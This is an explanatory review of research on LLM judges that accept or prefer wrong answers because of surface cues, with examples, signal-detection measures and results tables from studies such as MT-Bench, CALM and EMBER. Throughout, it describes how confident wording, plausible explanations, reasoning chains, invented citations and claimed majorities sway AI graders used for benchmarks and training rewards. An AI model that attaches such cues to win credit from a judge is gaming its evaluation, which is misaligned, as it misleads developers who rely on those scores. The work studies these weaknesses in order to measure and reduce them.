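# AI judges that accept confident, fluent but wrong answers in medicine, law and mathematics

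## How deference to a wrong answer is defined and measured

Large language models now grade much of what other language models write. Developers use them to score systems on benchmarks and to supply rewards during training, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. An LLM judge is a large language model that scores an answer or chooses between answers.

Suppose an AI judge grades answers to a medical question about which drug to give first in anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. The right answer is adrenaline. The judge marks "Give an antihistamine first" wrong but marks "Without any doubt, give an antihistamine first" right, even though both answers recommend the same wrong drug. This example is invented, but AI judges do make this kind of error.

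A surface cue is a feature of an answer that can change while the answer's correctness stays the same. The phrase "without any doubt" is one example, and length, vocabulary, layout and a claimed endorsement can be others. Wording that signals certainty is called a booster (or "strengthener" in some papers), and wording that signals doubt, such as "I am not sure", is called a hedge (or "weakener"). Deference means that a judge accepts or prefers a wrong answer because of a surface cue, when the same judge would have rejected it without the cue. Most of the difficulty in measuring deference is in establishing what the judge would have done without the cue.

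*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a few standard formats for AI judges. In pointwise judging, the judge scores one answer at a time. In pairwise judging, it sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either format can include a reference answer, a trusted solution that the judge reads alongside the answer it grades. Deference shows up in pointwise judging as a wrong answer that passes, and in pairwise judging as a wrong answer that beats a right one it would otherwise have lost to.

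In pairwise judging, the order of the answers can also affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the positions of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. An experimenter who adds a cue to one answer and tests only one order cannot separate the effect of the cue from the effect of position.

Related research studies models that must answer a question themselves after seeing someone else's claim. This task differs from grading, so results from one may not apply to the other.

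### Telling deference from ignorance

If the judge had marked both antihistamine answers right, its error would come from lacking or failing to use the fact that adrenaline comes first, not from a surface cue. A finding such as "the judge accepted 35 of 100 confident wrong answers" cannot separate this kind of error from deference, because the judge might have accepted all 35 in plain wording too. Comparing naturally occurring confident and hesitant wrong answers cannot separate them either, because the confident ones may contain subtler errors. A paired design can, by showing the judge the same answer with and without a surface cue and comparing the verdicts.

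Even if a judge can answer a question correctly by itself, its acceptance of a wrong answer doesn't show that confidence or fluency persuaded it, so the pairing is still needed. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the question asked for the total of a bookshop purchase, and GPT-4 gave the correct answer, $280, when asked directly. As a judge, it saw two wrong answers, $115 and $295, wrote out the right multiplications, but added them up to $295 and declared that answer correct. Neither answer was especially polished, so the presence of a wrong number was enough to mislead it.

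The same paper reports how often this happened on ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders. GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 cases. When it was given a reference solution that it had produced separately, the failures fell to 3 of 20. Since the solutions were its own, most of the 14 failures cannot be explained by an inability to solve the problems. They weren't deference in the strict sense either, because the test did not vary a cue. The sample is tiny and the model is old, but the reasoning still holds that deference should be measured by comparing verdicts on the same wrong answer with and without the cue.

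*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 judges a question about an image and a candidate answer, and varied only the explanation attached to the answer. On 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly by themselves. They rejected 84% of wrong answers presented without an explanation, and 77% when a persuasive argument was attached. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all 70 questions correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by 6.2 percentage points when the argument was added. Deference is measured by this drop in rejection rate, and doesn't include the 16% of wrong answers that the judges accepted without an explanation.

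Counting only the verdicts that flip from "wrong" to "right" is also misleading, because LLM judges are a little erratic and some verdicts will flip whatever the experimenter adds. Cai and colleagues included a control in which the explanation was empty filler. A judge accepted 10% of the wrong answers it had previously labelled "definitely incorrect" when the filler was added, compared with 36–39% when a plausible explanation was added. The raw flip count would therefore have overstated the effect, though a good part of it remains after accounting for the control. A fair count also subtracts the flips from acceptance to rejection.

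### When the rewrite changes the content

A paired design isolates the effect of tone only if both versions of an answer make the same claims. If the assured version of the anaphylaxis answer had read "As every emergency guideline states, give an antihistamine first," it would have added a false claim about guidelines. A judge that changed its verdict might then be responding to the tone or to the added claim, and the experiment could not distinguish between the two.

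Padding a sentence can easily change how much it claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked a language model to pad scientific sentences without changing what they asserted, and it added phrases such as "as is well known" and "in practice". Three human annotators then read the pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited. For 67.4% of the first 46 items, a majority found that one version claimed more than the other. Rewriting the padding model's instructions three times did not solve the problem. A simple program that searched for a fixed list of such phrases reduced the figure to 10.9% of another 46 items.

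Some cues were much safer to manipulate than others. Annotators agreed almost perfectly (0.97 or higher) about changes of formatting, register and word order, and nearly always found the meaning intact. Their agreement on the two kinds of edit that add length was only 0.69 and 0.40, below the threshold of 0.75 set in advance, so these edits were dropped from the study. The annotators never settled whether naming something more precisely makes a claim stronger. One usually said it did, and the other two almost never did. This makes it hard to test "technical" or "detailed" wording as a pure surface cue. Changing "an antihistamine" to "50 mg of intravenous diphenhydramine" makes the answer sound more expert, but it also commits the answer to a particular drug, dose and route.

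Confidence raises a similar problem, but one that is easier to solve. Chen and colleagues treat removing a hedge as a change of content because their judges had to decide whether a claim went further than its evidence, and deleting "may" makes a claim go further. If the judge must decide only whether an antihistamine is the right first drug, the hedge doesn't matter, because the answer is wrong with or without it. Whether an edit counts as superficial therefore depends on what the experimenter asked the judge to grade, which is unclear if the prompt mentions only "quality".

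Resistance to surface cues is useful only in a judge that can also tell right from wrong, since a judge that returns the same verdict for everything would resist them perfectly. The same study therefore also measured how often judges change their verdict when an edit changes the correct one. With thresholds set so that every judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of harmless edits, seven judges kept it on 94.5% of them on average, but changed it on only 31.9% of edits that changed the correct verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, at 56.1%. These are mostly small or cheap models and the task is narrow, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest judges.

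### Error rates, discriminability and criterion

Two rates describe a pointwise judge. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of right answers it rejects. Names and units vary between papers. Cai and colleagues report a "correct rejection rate", which is one minus the false acceptance rate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) applies the two rates to single items on a grading checklist rather than to whole answers.

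The cue effect is the change in the false acceptance rate that the cue brings about:

P(accept | wrong, cue) − P(accept | wrong, no cue)

This number is the core measurement of deference, but it leaves out what the cue does to right answers. A judge might accept more wrong answers because the cue confuses it, or because the cue makes it more generous to everything. Signal detection theory, whose standard text is a 1966 book by the psychologists Green and Swets, separates these possibilities. It treats the judge as if every answer gave it some impression of correctness, stronger on average for right answers, and as if it accepted whatever exceeds a threshold. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold:

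d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

The hit rate is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. A negative c means the judge is lenient.

A hypothetical judge grades 100 right and 100 wrong answers. When the answers are worded plainly, it accepts 80 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Adding a cue to every answer raises those numbers to 90 and 35.

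| Where the cue is | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 80 | 20 | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| On every answer | 90 | 35 | 77.5% | 1.67 | −0.45 |
| On wrong answers only | 80 | 35 | 72.5% | 1.23 | −0.23 |
| On right answers only | 90 | 20 | 85% | 2.12 | −0.22 |

The cue effect is 15 percentage points. When every answer carries the cue, discriminability hardly changes (1.68 to 1.67), while the criterion drops from 0 to about −0.45. The judge has become more lenient but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy changes little because the judge accepts ten more right answers as well as fifteen more wrong ones. But people who rely on the accepted answers are worse off, because the share that are right falls from 80% (80 of 100) to 72% (90 of 125).

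In the lower half of the table, accuracy falls to 72.5% when only the wrong answers carry the cue, and d′ appears to fall as well, although the judge treats each kind of answer exactly as it did before. When only the right answers carry the cue, the judge looks better than it is. A good score on an ordinary benchmark is therefore weak evidence against deference, because deference to confidence raises the score where confident answers happen to be correct.

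How much a stricter threshold can repair also depends on whether the right answers carry the cue. Suppose the person running the judge raises the threshold until the number of cued wrong answers that pass is back down to 20 out of 100. If the right answers carry the cue too, 80 of them still pass, so little is lost. If they are plainly worded, only about 65 pass, under the model's assumptions.

The main experiment of Cai and colleagues provides a real counterpart to the second row of the table. It used 96 wrong and 84 right answers about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to induce errors, and no judge saw a reference answer. Adding an ordinary written justification raised the average false acceptance rate from 57.6% to 70.3%, a cue effect of 12.7 points, and lowered the false rejection rate from 23.3% to 12.6%. The criterion moved by −0.39, and by −0.45 when the explanation was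 a step-by-step chain of reasoning. The average change in d′ was between +0.04 and +0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. Accuracy fell from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, depending on the kind of explanation. For one judge, Gemma 3-27B, accuracy rose even though it rejected fewer wrong answers.

These figures have several limitations. The judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers even without explanations, so most of their false acceptances in this set were not deference. The experimenters ran the commercial models at their lowest reasoning settings, and two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when explanations came with them. An explanation is also an imperfect surface cue, because it adds claims even when the final answer stays the same. Finally, the shift in c would be the same whether the judge became more willing to accept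 answers or the explanation made every answer look somewhat better.

Leniency differs a lot between judges even without an added cue. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 60 judge designs whose accuracy averages 96.5% and ranges only from 92.7% to 98.3%. On the borderline items that the paper calls "near-agreement", some models, including GPT-5.5, were never lenient, while Gemini 3.7 Flash always was, a difference that the accuracy figures conceal. It therefore makes sense to compare each judge's verdicts with and without the cue before comparing it with other judges.

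The sign convention for c varies between papers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which models an LLM that must accept or reject another system's recommendation, uses the opposite convention, so a more negative c means a stronger tendency to reject. Longer text also does not necessarily make a judge more likely to accept an answer. The same paper hypothesizes that longer records of the work make the reviewer more suspicious, because they contain more steps that it cannot verify. Some manipulations change discriminability as well as the criterion. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is, changed both.

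### The early tests: MT-Bench and CALM

Paired tests of LLM judges go back at least to the MT-Bench paper of 2023. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and inserted the reworded items before the originals. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). All three correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so the padding caused the failures. The test showed that added length alone could make a judge prefer an answer, but it did not measure deference as defined above because it did not use wrong answers.

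A year later, *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into CALM, a catalogue of twelve judge biases with an automatic way to provoke each one. Some concern the text of the answer: its length, its emotional tone or an invented citation. Others concern how the answers are presented to the judge, such as their order, the names of the models behind them, the author's social identity, a claimed majority opinion or an irrelevant remark. The rest cover favouritism towards the judge's own answers, the effects of knowing that an answer is a revision and of step-by-step reasoning by the judge, and failure to notice faulty logic.

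For most of these biases, CALM reports a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change. It also reports a consistency rate, the share that stay the same when the judge repeats the comparison with nothing changed. The gap between the two rates indicates how much the change affected the verdicts. All figures below are percentages of unchanged verdicts.

| Judge | Longer text | Emotional tone | Repeat only (factual set) | Invented citation | Claimed majority | Repeat only (preference set) |
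|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.0 | 80.4 | 99.8 | 66.2 | 68.8 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 65.3 | 99.0 | 84.6 | 63.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-4o | 97.7 | 69.9 | 99.8 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 92.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.7 | 67.9 | 97.0 | 79.6 | 69.0 | 88.4 |
| Claude-3.5 | 95.2 | 66.0 | 99.9 | 86.5 | 61.0 | 91.5 |
| Qwen2 | 88.4 | 65.1 | 99.4 | 77.9 | 71.0 | 90.4 |

GPT-4-Turbo changed its judgment almost as often when nothing had changed as when it was shown invented citations, so its results are weak evidence that such citations, an obvious concern in law, sway it. The same caveat does not apply to ChatGPT's drop from 90.6 to 66.2, or to Claude-3.5's fall to 61.0 when it was told that most people preferred one answer.

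CALM measures something broader than deference, because its robustness rate counts every changed verdict, whichever way it changed. The low rates for emotional tone come from judges that stopped choosing the better answer after it was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, which is nearly the opposite of deference. The citation and majority tests used general preference data, where the losing answer need not be wrong. The rewriting model was instructed not to change whether an answer was correct, but its rewrites had no human check like the one that later caught so many of the padded sentences in the study by Chen and colleagues.

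Newer models have long since replaced every judge in both studies. The old percentages are of historical interest by now.

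## Confident and hedged wording around an unchanged answer

The simplest surface cue is a few words of certainty or doubt, as in "Adrenaline, undoubtedly" or "I'm not sure, but adrenaline". *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests how AI judges respond to such wording. Its benchmark, EMBER (Epistemic Marker Benchmark for Evaluator Robustness), has pointwise and pairwise parts.

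The pointwise part contains 2,000 answers to general-knowledge questions. GPT-4 and New Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot, each wrote half of them, and people labelled each answer right or wrong. GPT-4o then made two new versions of each answer, one with a booster and one with a hedge, under instructions to keep the meaning the same. The researchers checked the rewrites and corrected about 2% by hand. They drew the phrases from the twenty boosters and twenty hedges that language models use most, in proportion to how often models use them. The most common booster was "I am confident" and the most common hedge was "I'm not sure". The judge saw the question, a reference answer and the candidate answer, and replied only "Yes" or "No".

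The pairwise part contains 823 instructions, each with one right and one wrong response and no reference answer. Each response can be plain, boosted with confident wording or hedged with uncertain wording, which makes nine combinations. In one example, the task is to find the first prime number above 50. The right response gives 53 but begins "I'm not sure", while the wrong one gives 51 "with a high degree of certainty". Every judge evaluated each pair in both orders, and the results are averaged over the two.

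The five judges, all from 2024 and now old, were GPT-3.5-turbo (January), GPT-4-turbo (April), GPT-4o (August) and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. Newer models penalise hedges too. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found this in *Style Over Substance?*, where six models reviewed rewritten research papers.

### Grading against a reference answer

These results cover the 1,000 answers that GPT-4 wrote, 844 right and 156 wrong. Each cell gives the percentage that the judge accepted.

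| Judge | Right, plain | Right, boosted | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, boosted | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 38.4 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 26.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 16.7 | 11.4 |

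Every judge accepted fewer right answers when the answers were hedged. The share accepted fell from 92.7% to 73.7% for GPT-4o and from 95.0% to 47.8% for Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B thus rejected more than half of the hedged right answers, even though it had a trusted answer to compare each one with.

Across the five judges and the two sources of answers, adding a booster to a wrong answer lowered the false acceptance rate in seven of the ten cases and left it unchanged in one. In the other two, the judges accepted one or two more answers out of 153. When given a reference answer, these judges therefore showed almost no deference to certainty. Their main mistake was to reject right answers that sounded uncertain.

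The GPT-4-turbo row above differs from the one in the main table of *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, where the model accepts hedged right answers slightly more often than plain ones. The paper describes GPT-4-turbo as an exception that prefers answers with markers. The exception looks like a clerical error, because pooling the paper's separate figures for the two question sets gives the same numbers with the columns for right and wrong answers swapped. With the columns corrected, GPT-4-turbo penalises hedges as the other models do, but less.

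Hedging made the judges stricter. GPT-4o's signal-detection criterion c rose from about −0.27 to +0.29, and its discriminability d′ fell from about 2.4 to 1.8, although the d′ estimate rests on only 156 wrong answers. The explanations in the study by Cai and colleagues had shifted c the other way, toward leniency.

Some of EMBER's hedges come close to withdrawing the answer. "Seems unlikely", "I don't know" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer" together make up about 21% of the hedges, and a strict grader might reasonably refuse to count "I don't know, but it was Neil Young" as an answer. The published tables pool all the hedges, so it is impossible to tell how much of GPT-4o's 19-point loss comes from such phrases. In principle they could explain most of it, but they cannot account for Llama-3-8B's 47-point loss.

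### Choosing between a hedged right answer and a boosted wrong one

In pairwise judging, penalizing the right response favors the wrong one. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the right response.

| Judge | Both plain | Right hedged, wrong boosted | Right hedged, wrong plain | Right plain, wrong boosted | Right boosted, wrong plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 52.2 | 46.8 | 84.1 | 67.4 |
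| Llama-3-70B | 88.5 | 75.8 | 72.0 | 90.4 | 83.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3 | 63.4 | 58.0 | 81.7 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9 | 88.8 | 86.3 | 93.9 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 90.3 | 88.3 | 95.1 | 90.9 |

When judges compared a correct response in hedged wording with a wrong one in confident wording, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 52.2%, barely better than chance, while GPT-4o's fell only from 93.3% to 90.3%.

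The hedged right response lost to the boosted wrong one because of the hedge, not because the wrong one sounded sure. The next column shows that the hedged right response did even worse against a plain wrong response, with all five judges (46.8% for Llama-3-8B and 88.3% for GPT-4o). Boosting the wrong response therefore made the losses slightly smaller. When the right response was plain, a boosted wrong response also lost more often than a plain wrong one.

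Most of the judges therefore ranked plain wording first, boosted wording second and hedged wording last. Boosted wording helped only against hedged wording. A right response did 2.4 to 9.6 points worse against a plainly worded wrong one when it contained a booster, and 5.0 to 30.2 points worse when it contained a hedge.

When both responses were hedged, every judge's accuracy stayed within four percentage points of its accuracy on the plain versions. Individual verdicts were less stable than accuracy. Llama-3-8B changed 22.1% of its verdicts, but the changes towards the right response and towards the wrong one nearly cancelled out.

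The confidence items in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) pair a plain right answer with an emphatic wrong one, a case in which EMBER's judges did better than usual. A benchmark built from such pairs would miss judges' tendency to mark down right answers that are hedged.

### Whether caveats win credit

In EMBER, all five judges accepted right answers less often when they were hedged, whichever chatbot had written them. For bare expressions of doubt, this contradicts some people's claim that caveats win credit with an AI judge by making an answer look balanced and scrupulous. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had language models score interview answers for hiring. Hedged answers averaged 2.610 and confident ones 3.276, and every model tested scored the confident ones higher.

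The claim may still hold for caveats that add information. "Adrenaline first, though patients on beta-blockers may respond poorly" qualifies the advice, and a judge could fairly credit that, whereas "I'm not sure, but adrenaline" adds only doubt. EMBER tests only caveats that express doubt. Judges also differ in which attributes they favour. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare responses on 87 attributes, then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. The average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.609, so a caveat that helps a response with one judge may make no difference with another.

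The penalty on bare hedges can be large enough to reverse a ranking of models. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* also had Llama-3-70B compare the outputs of GPT-4o with those of GPT-3.5-turbo on instructions where both, one or neither of the two outputs could be right. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons, but only 22.8% after hedges were added to its outputs. That drop of 36 points is about twice as large as any the same judge showed in the main pairwise test, probably because many of these pairs did not differ in correctness, which left more room for wording to decide the verdict. A developer who trained a model to admit uncertainty and measured progress with such a judge would see the model apparently get worse.

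### What people and prompts did on the same task

The EMBER researchers also tested nine human judges, all proficient English speakers recruited through a university's online community, on 100 of the question-answering items. Three graded the plain versions, three the boosted and three the hedged. The groups' accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0%, respectively.

The difference between 87.3% and 87.0% is a single verdict out of 300. The check is too small to rule out a slight penalty for hedging, especially as different people graded each version, but a ten-point drop like GPT-4o's over all 2,000 answers would probably have shown up. The annotators were not specialists and didn't need to be, because the right answer was on the screen next to the one they were grading. The check therefore shows that people can ignore hedges when they match an answer to a key, but not how a doctor or lawyer judges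 an unfamiliar claim without one. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that ordinary readers rely too much on confident wording.

Two prompt changes, both tested only on Llama-3-70B, gave mixed results. One added the warning "The epistemic markers in the output may be deceiving." The other used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict.

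| Prompt | Pairwise: both plain | Pairwise: right hedged, wrong boosted | Pointwise: right answers accepted, plain | Pointwise: right answers accepted, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.5 | 75.8 | 94.8 | 91.8 |
| With warning | 88.3 | 78.9 | 93.6 | 89.3 |
| With reasoning | 94.8 | 90.5 | 93.6 | 80.0 |

Reasoning helped a lot in pairwise judging, raising accuracy on plain pairs and cutting the loss in the decisive case from 12.7 points to 4.3. It hurt pointwise judging, where the penalty on hedged right answers from GPT-4 grew from 3.0 points to 13.6. The warning also narrowed the pairwise gap a little and widened the pointwise one. The paper concludes that both reasoning and the warning improve robustness, but its pointwise figures don't support this.

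### Research papers rewritten with more or less confidence

The October 2026 experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested newer models than EMBER did, and used long documents instead of short answers. It used 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper once in a high-confidence style and once in a low-confidence style, under instructions to keep every result, number and citation and the scope of every claim. Six models then reviewed the versions separately and gave each an overall score from 1 to 10.

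All six models scored the confident version higher more often than the hedged one. Among the three commercial models, all from 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher on 40% of papers and the hedged version higher on 6%. The figures were 20% and 8% for GPT-5.5 and 36% and 27% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, with ties on the remaining papers. The average score differences were small, at most 0.4 points for these three, but many papers sit close to the acceptance threshold, which the researchers set at 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 21.0% of the papers above the threshold only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hedged version.

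Random variation explains some of these flips. When Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed an identical paper repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, compared with about 0.5 for the other two, and its decisions flipped often in both directions (15.1% and 10.1%). Claude Opus 5 also rewrote the papers to resemble the English of native and of non-native speakers, which in effect served as a control. None of the six reviewers significantly preferred either version, so rewriting alone does not produce a consistent preference. The review prompt also made little difference, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which kept its preference under two shorter prompts.

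The confident versions have more boosters and the hedged versions have more hedges, but the number of hedges changed far more. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6, while boosters ranged only from 0.7 to 3.2. To separate the effects of boosters and hedges, the researchers added phrases from fixed lists to the rewrites or removed them, then had the three commercial models review the results. The last three columns show the percentage of papers that scored higher before the edit and the percentage that scored higher after it.

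| Edit | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove boosters from the confident version | 0.7 → 0.7 | 3.2 → 1.4 | 15 / 14 | 23 / 14 | 31 / 28 |
| Add hedges to the confident version | 0.7 → 7.0 | 3.2 → 3.3 | 23 / 7 | 39 / 6 | 40 / 26 |
| Add boosters to the hedged version | 13.6 → 12.3 | 0.8 → 2.9 | 21 / 7 | 23 / 12 | 37 / 22 |

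Removing boosters from a text with few hedges tests the effect of certainty, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the papers significantly lower without them. Adding hedges while keeping the boosters tests the effect of doubt, and all three models gave the papers lower scores. Adding boosters to the hedged version tests whether certainty can make up for doubt, but the papers scored lower than before.

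This fits EMBER's pattern, with two reservations. The edits added about six hedges per thousand words but added or removed only about two boosters, so the table does not show that one hedge lowers a score more than one booster raises it. Adding phrases by rule can also produce clumsy prose, which may have lowered the reviewers' scores. The evidence for a hedging penalty doesn't come only from those edits, since all six models also scored the fluent low-confidence rewrites below the original papers. No similar result supports the penalty for adding boosters to a hedged paper, and text that alternates between emphasis and doubt might read badly to anyone.

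Confidently worded answers did not reliably score higher than the same answers in their original wording either. GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Gemma 3 scored the confident versions higher, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them lower, and the other two models showed no significant difference.

A paper has no single correct score in the way that a general-knowledge question has a correct answer. When a reviewer gives the confident version a 5 and the hedged version a 4, nobody can say which score is wrong, so the experiment can measure inconsistency but not count false acceptances. The two versions may also deserve different scores, because peer reviewers often assess the strength of a claim, and hedging can change that strength. For example, one of the sample rewrites changed "evaluate" to "attempt to assess", which is a weaker claim.

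The scores for separate criteria are a stronger sign of error. All six reviewers gave the confident versions higher marks for evidence, meaning how well the experiments support the claims. If anything, the same experiments support a cautious claim better than a bold one, so a reviewer that raises its evidence mark when the wording becomes bolder is making a mistake, even if the correct mark is unknown.

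A model that agreed closely with human reviewers could still prefer confident wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the original papers were closer to the average human score than an individual human reviewer's were, yet it had the strongest preference for confident wording of the three commercial models.

### When a hedge is evidence

A defender of the judges could reply that people tend to hedge when they are unsure, and that unsure people are wrong more often. If language models do the same, a judge that cannot check an answer has good reason to trust it less when it is hedged.

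In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once with a key piece of information removed, and recorded whether the models hedged without being asked to. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Hedging is therefore a real but weak sign of error. The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without any hedge. The probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounded less certain than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half, was 0.56 (the AUROC), compared with 0.5 for guessing.

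Asking models for their confidence as a number doesn't give a much clearer signal. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 30 models rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the probabilities the models internally assigned to those answers. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135. The study used requested ratings rather than hedges in ordinary prose, and internal probabilities are an imperfect measure of uncertainty. Still, the result gives little reason to treat a model's stated doubt as a measure of its internal uncertainty.

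The figures from Sadi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much a hedge should count. Their models hedged 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, which leaves 75.3% and 88.9% unhedged. Suppose that a judge compares one hedged and one unhedged answer, that exactly one of them is right, and that these rates apply. The hedge multiplies the odds that the hedged answer is the wrong one by

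(0.247 × 0.889) / (0.111 × 0.753) ≈ 2.6

A judge that would otherwise prefer the hedged answer should then switch only if its confidence was below about 72% (2.6 / 3.6). GPT-4o's loss of five points when the right response was hedged and the wrong one plain could therefore be reasonable, because it may have switched only on pairs where its confidence was low. Llama-3-8B abandoned about 40% of its correct verdicts, which is harder to justify unless its confidence was low on nearly all of them. The estimate is based on short factual answers by five models, and hedging by other writers may be more or less informative.

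The defence fails when the judge has a reference answer. If the reference is "Neil Young" and the candidate answer is "I'm not sure, but Neil Young", the match shows that the answer is right, and the writer's doubt is no further evidence either way. The same is true whenever the judge can check the answer by working out a sum or running a program. Most of the penalties in EMBER's pointwise test were therefore errors, the exceptions being those for phrases that arguably withdrew the answer.

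The purpose of the grading also matters. A judge that scores usefulness may fairly mark down "I'm not sure, but adrenaline", because anaphylaxis is an emergency and the first treatment is well established. But if the evidence on a treatment is divided, an accurate answer includes the hedge, and a judge that prefers the unhedged version rewards a false claim about how much doctors know.

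## Wrong answers accompanied by fluent reasoning or persuasive remarks

In the EMBER tests with a reference answer, a few confident words almost never made a judge accept a wrong answer. Many answers now come with much more text, such as the long chain of steps a reasoning model writes before it answers. A developer can pass those steps to the judge, hoping they will help it catch mistakes, but they could also make a wrong answer look well supported.

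In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this by having judges assess each answer twice, once alone and once with the reasoning that had produced it. One model, the generator, answered 500 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions (simple factual questions), HotpotQA (questions that require several facts), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems). The judges saw no reference answer and replied with one word, "certain" if they were sure that the answer was right or "uncertain" if not.

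The paper's "overconfidence" column gives the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted, and its "conservativeness" column gives the share that were right but rejected. Dividing the first by the share of answers that were wrong, and the second by the share that were right, gives each judge's error rates. For example, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, got 76.8% of its answers to Natural Questions wrong. When it judged those answers, its "overconfidence" was 38.2%, so its false acceptance rate was 38.2 / 76.8, or about 50%. The table gives the converted rates for all ten judges, in percent.

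| Judge | Wrong accepted, answer alone | Wrong accepted, with reasoning | Right rejected, answer alone | Right rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 86 | 16 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50 | 81 | 16 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75 | 80 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77 | 92 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58 | 74 | 6 | 6 |
| GLM-4-32B | 61 | 83 | 3 | 1 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19 | 57 | 25 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 11 | 17 |
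| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 9 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 9 | 44 |

Tu and colleagues class the first seven judges as weak, and all seven accepted more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning. GPT-4o accepted about as many. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted far fewer, which Tu and colleagues attribute to strong judges finding errors in the reasoning.

That explanation is doubtful, because the same two judges also rejected far more right answers. Claude's false rejection rate rose from 9% to 44%. Its agreement with the correct labels rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but 76.8% of the answers in the set are wrong, so a judge that always replied "uncertain" would score 76.8%. Claude became much stricter, with its signal-detection criterion moving from about −0.4 to +0.6, but apparently no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as its discriminability went from about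 1.9 to 1.6.

The same calculation gives every judge in the table a lower d′ with reasoning, by between 0.1 and 0.7. There were only 116 right answers, so most of the individual drops could be due to chance, and the ten judges graded the same answers, so their results aren't independent. Still, these figures show no sign that the reasoning helped any of the judges.

The judges may be strict partly because the reasoning they see expresses doubt, and LLM judges penalise hedges. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-8B answers that Toyota came to the United States in 1958, but its reasoning mentions that some sources might give 1957, which is the reference answer. Judges must also reply in one word, so a judge that lacks the relevant knowledge has to reply "uncertain", which the paper counts as a rejection.

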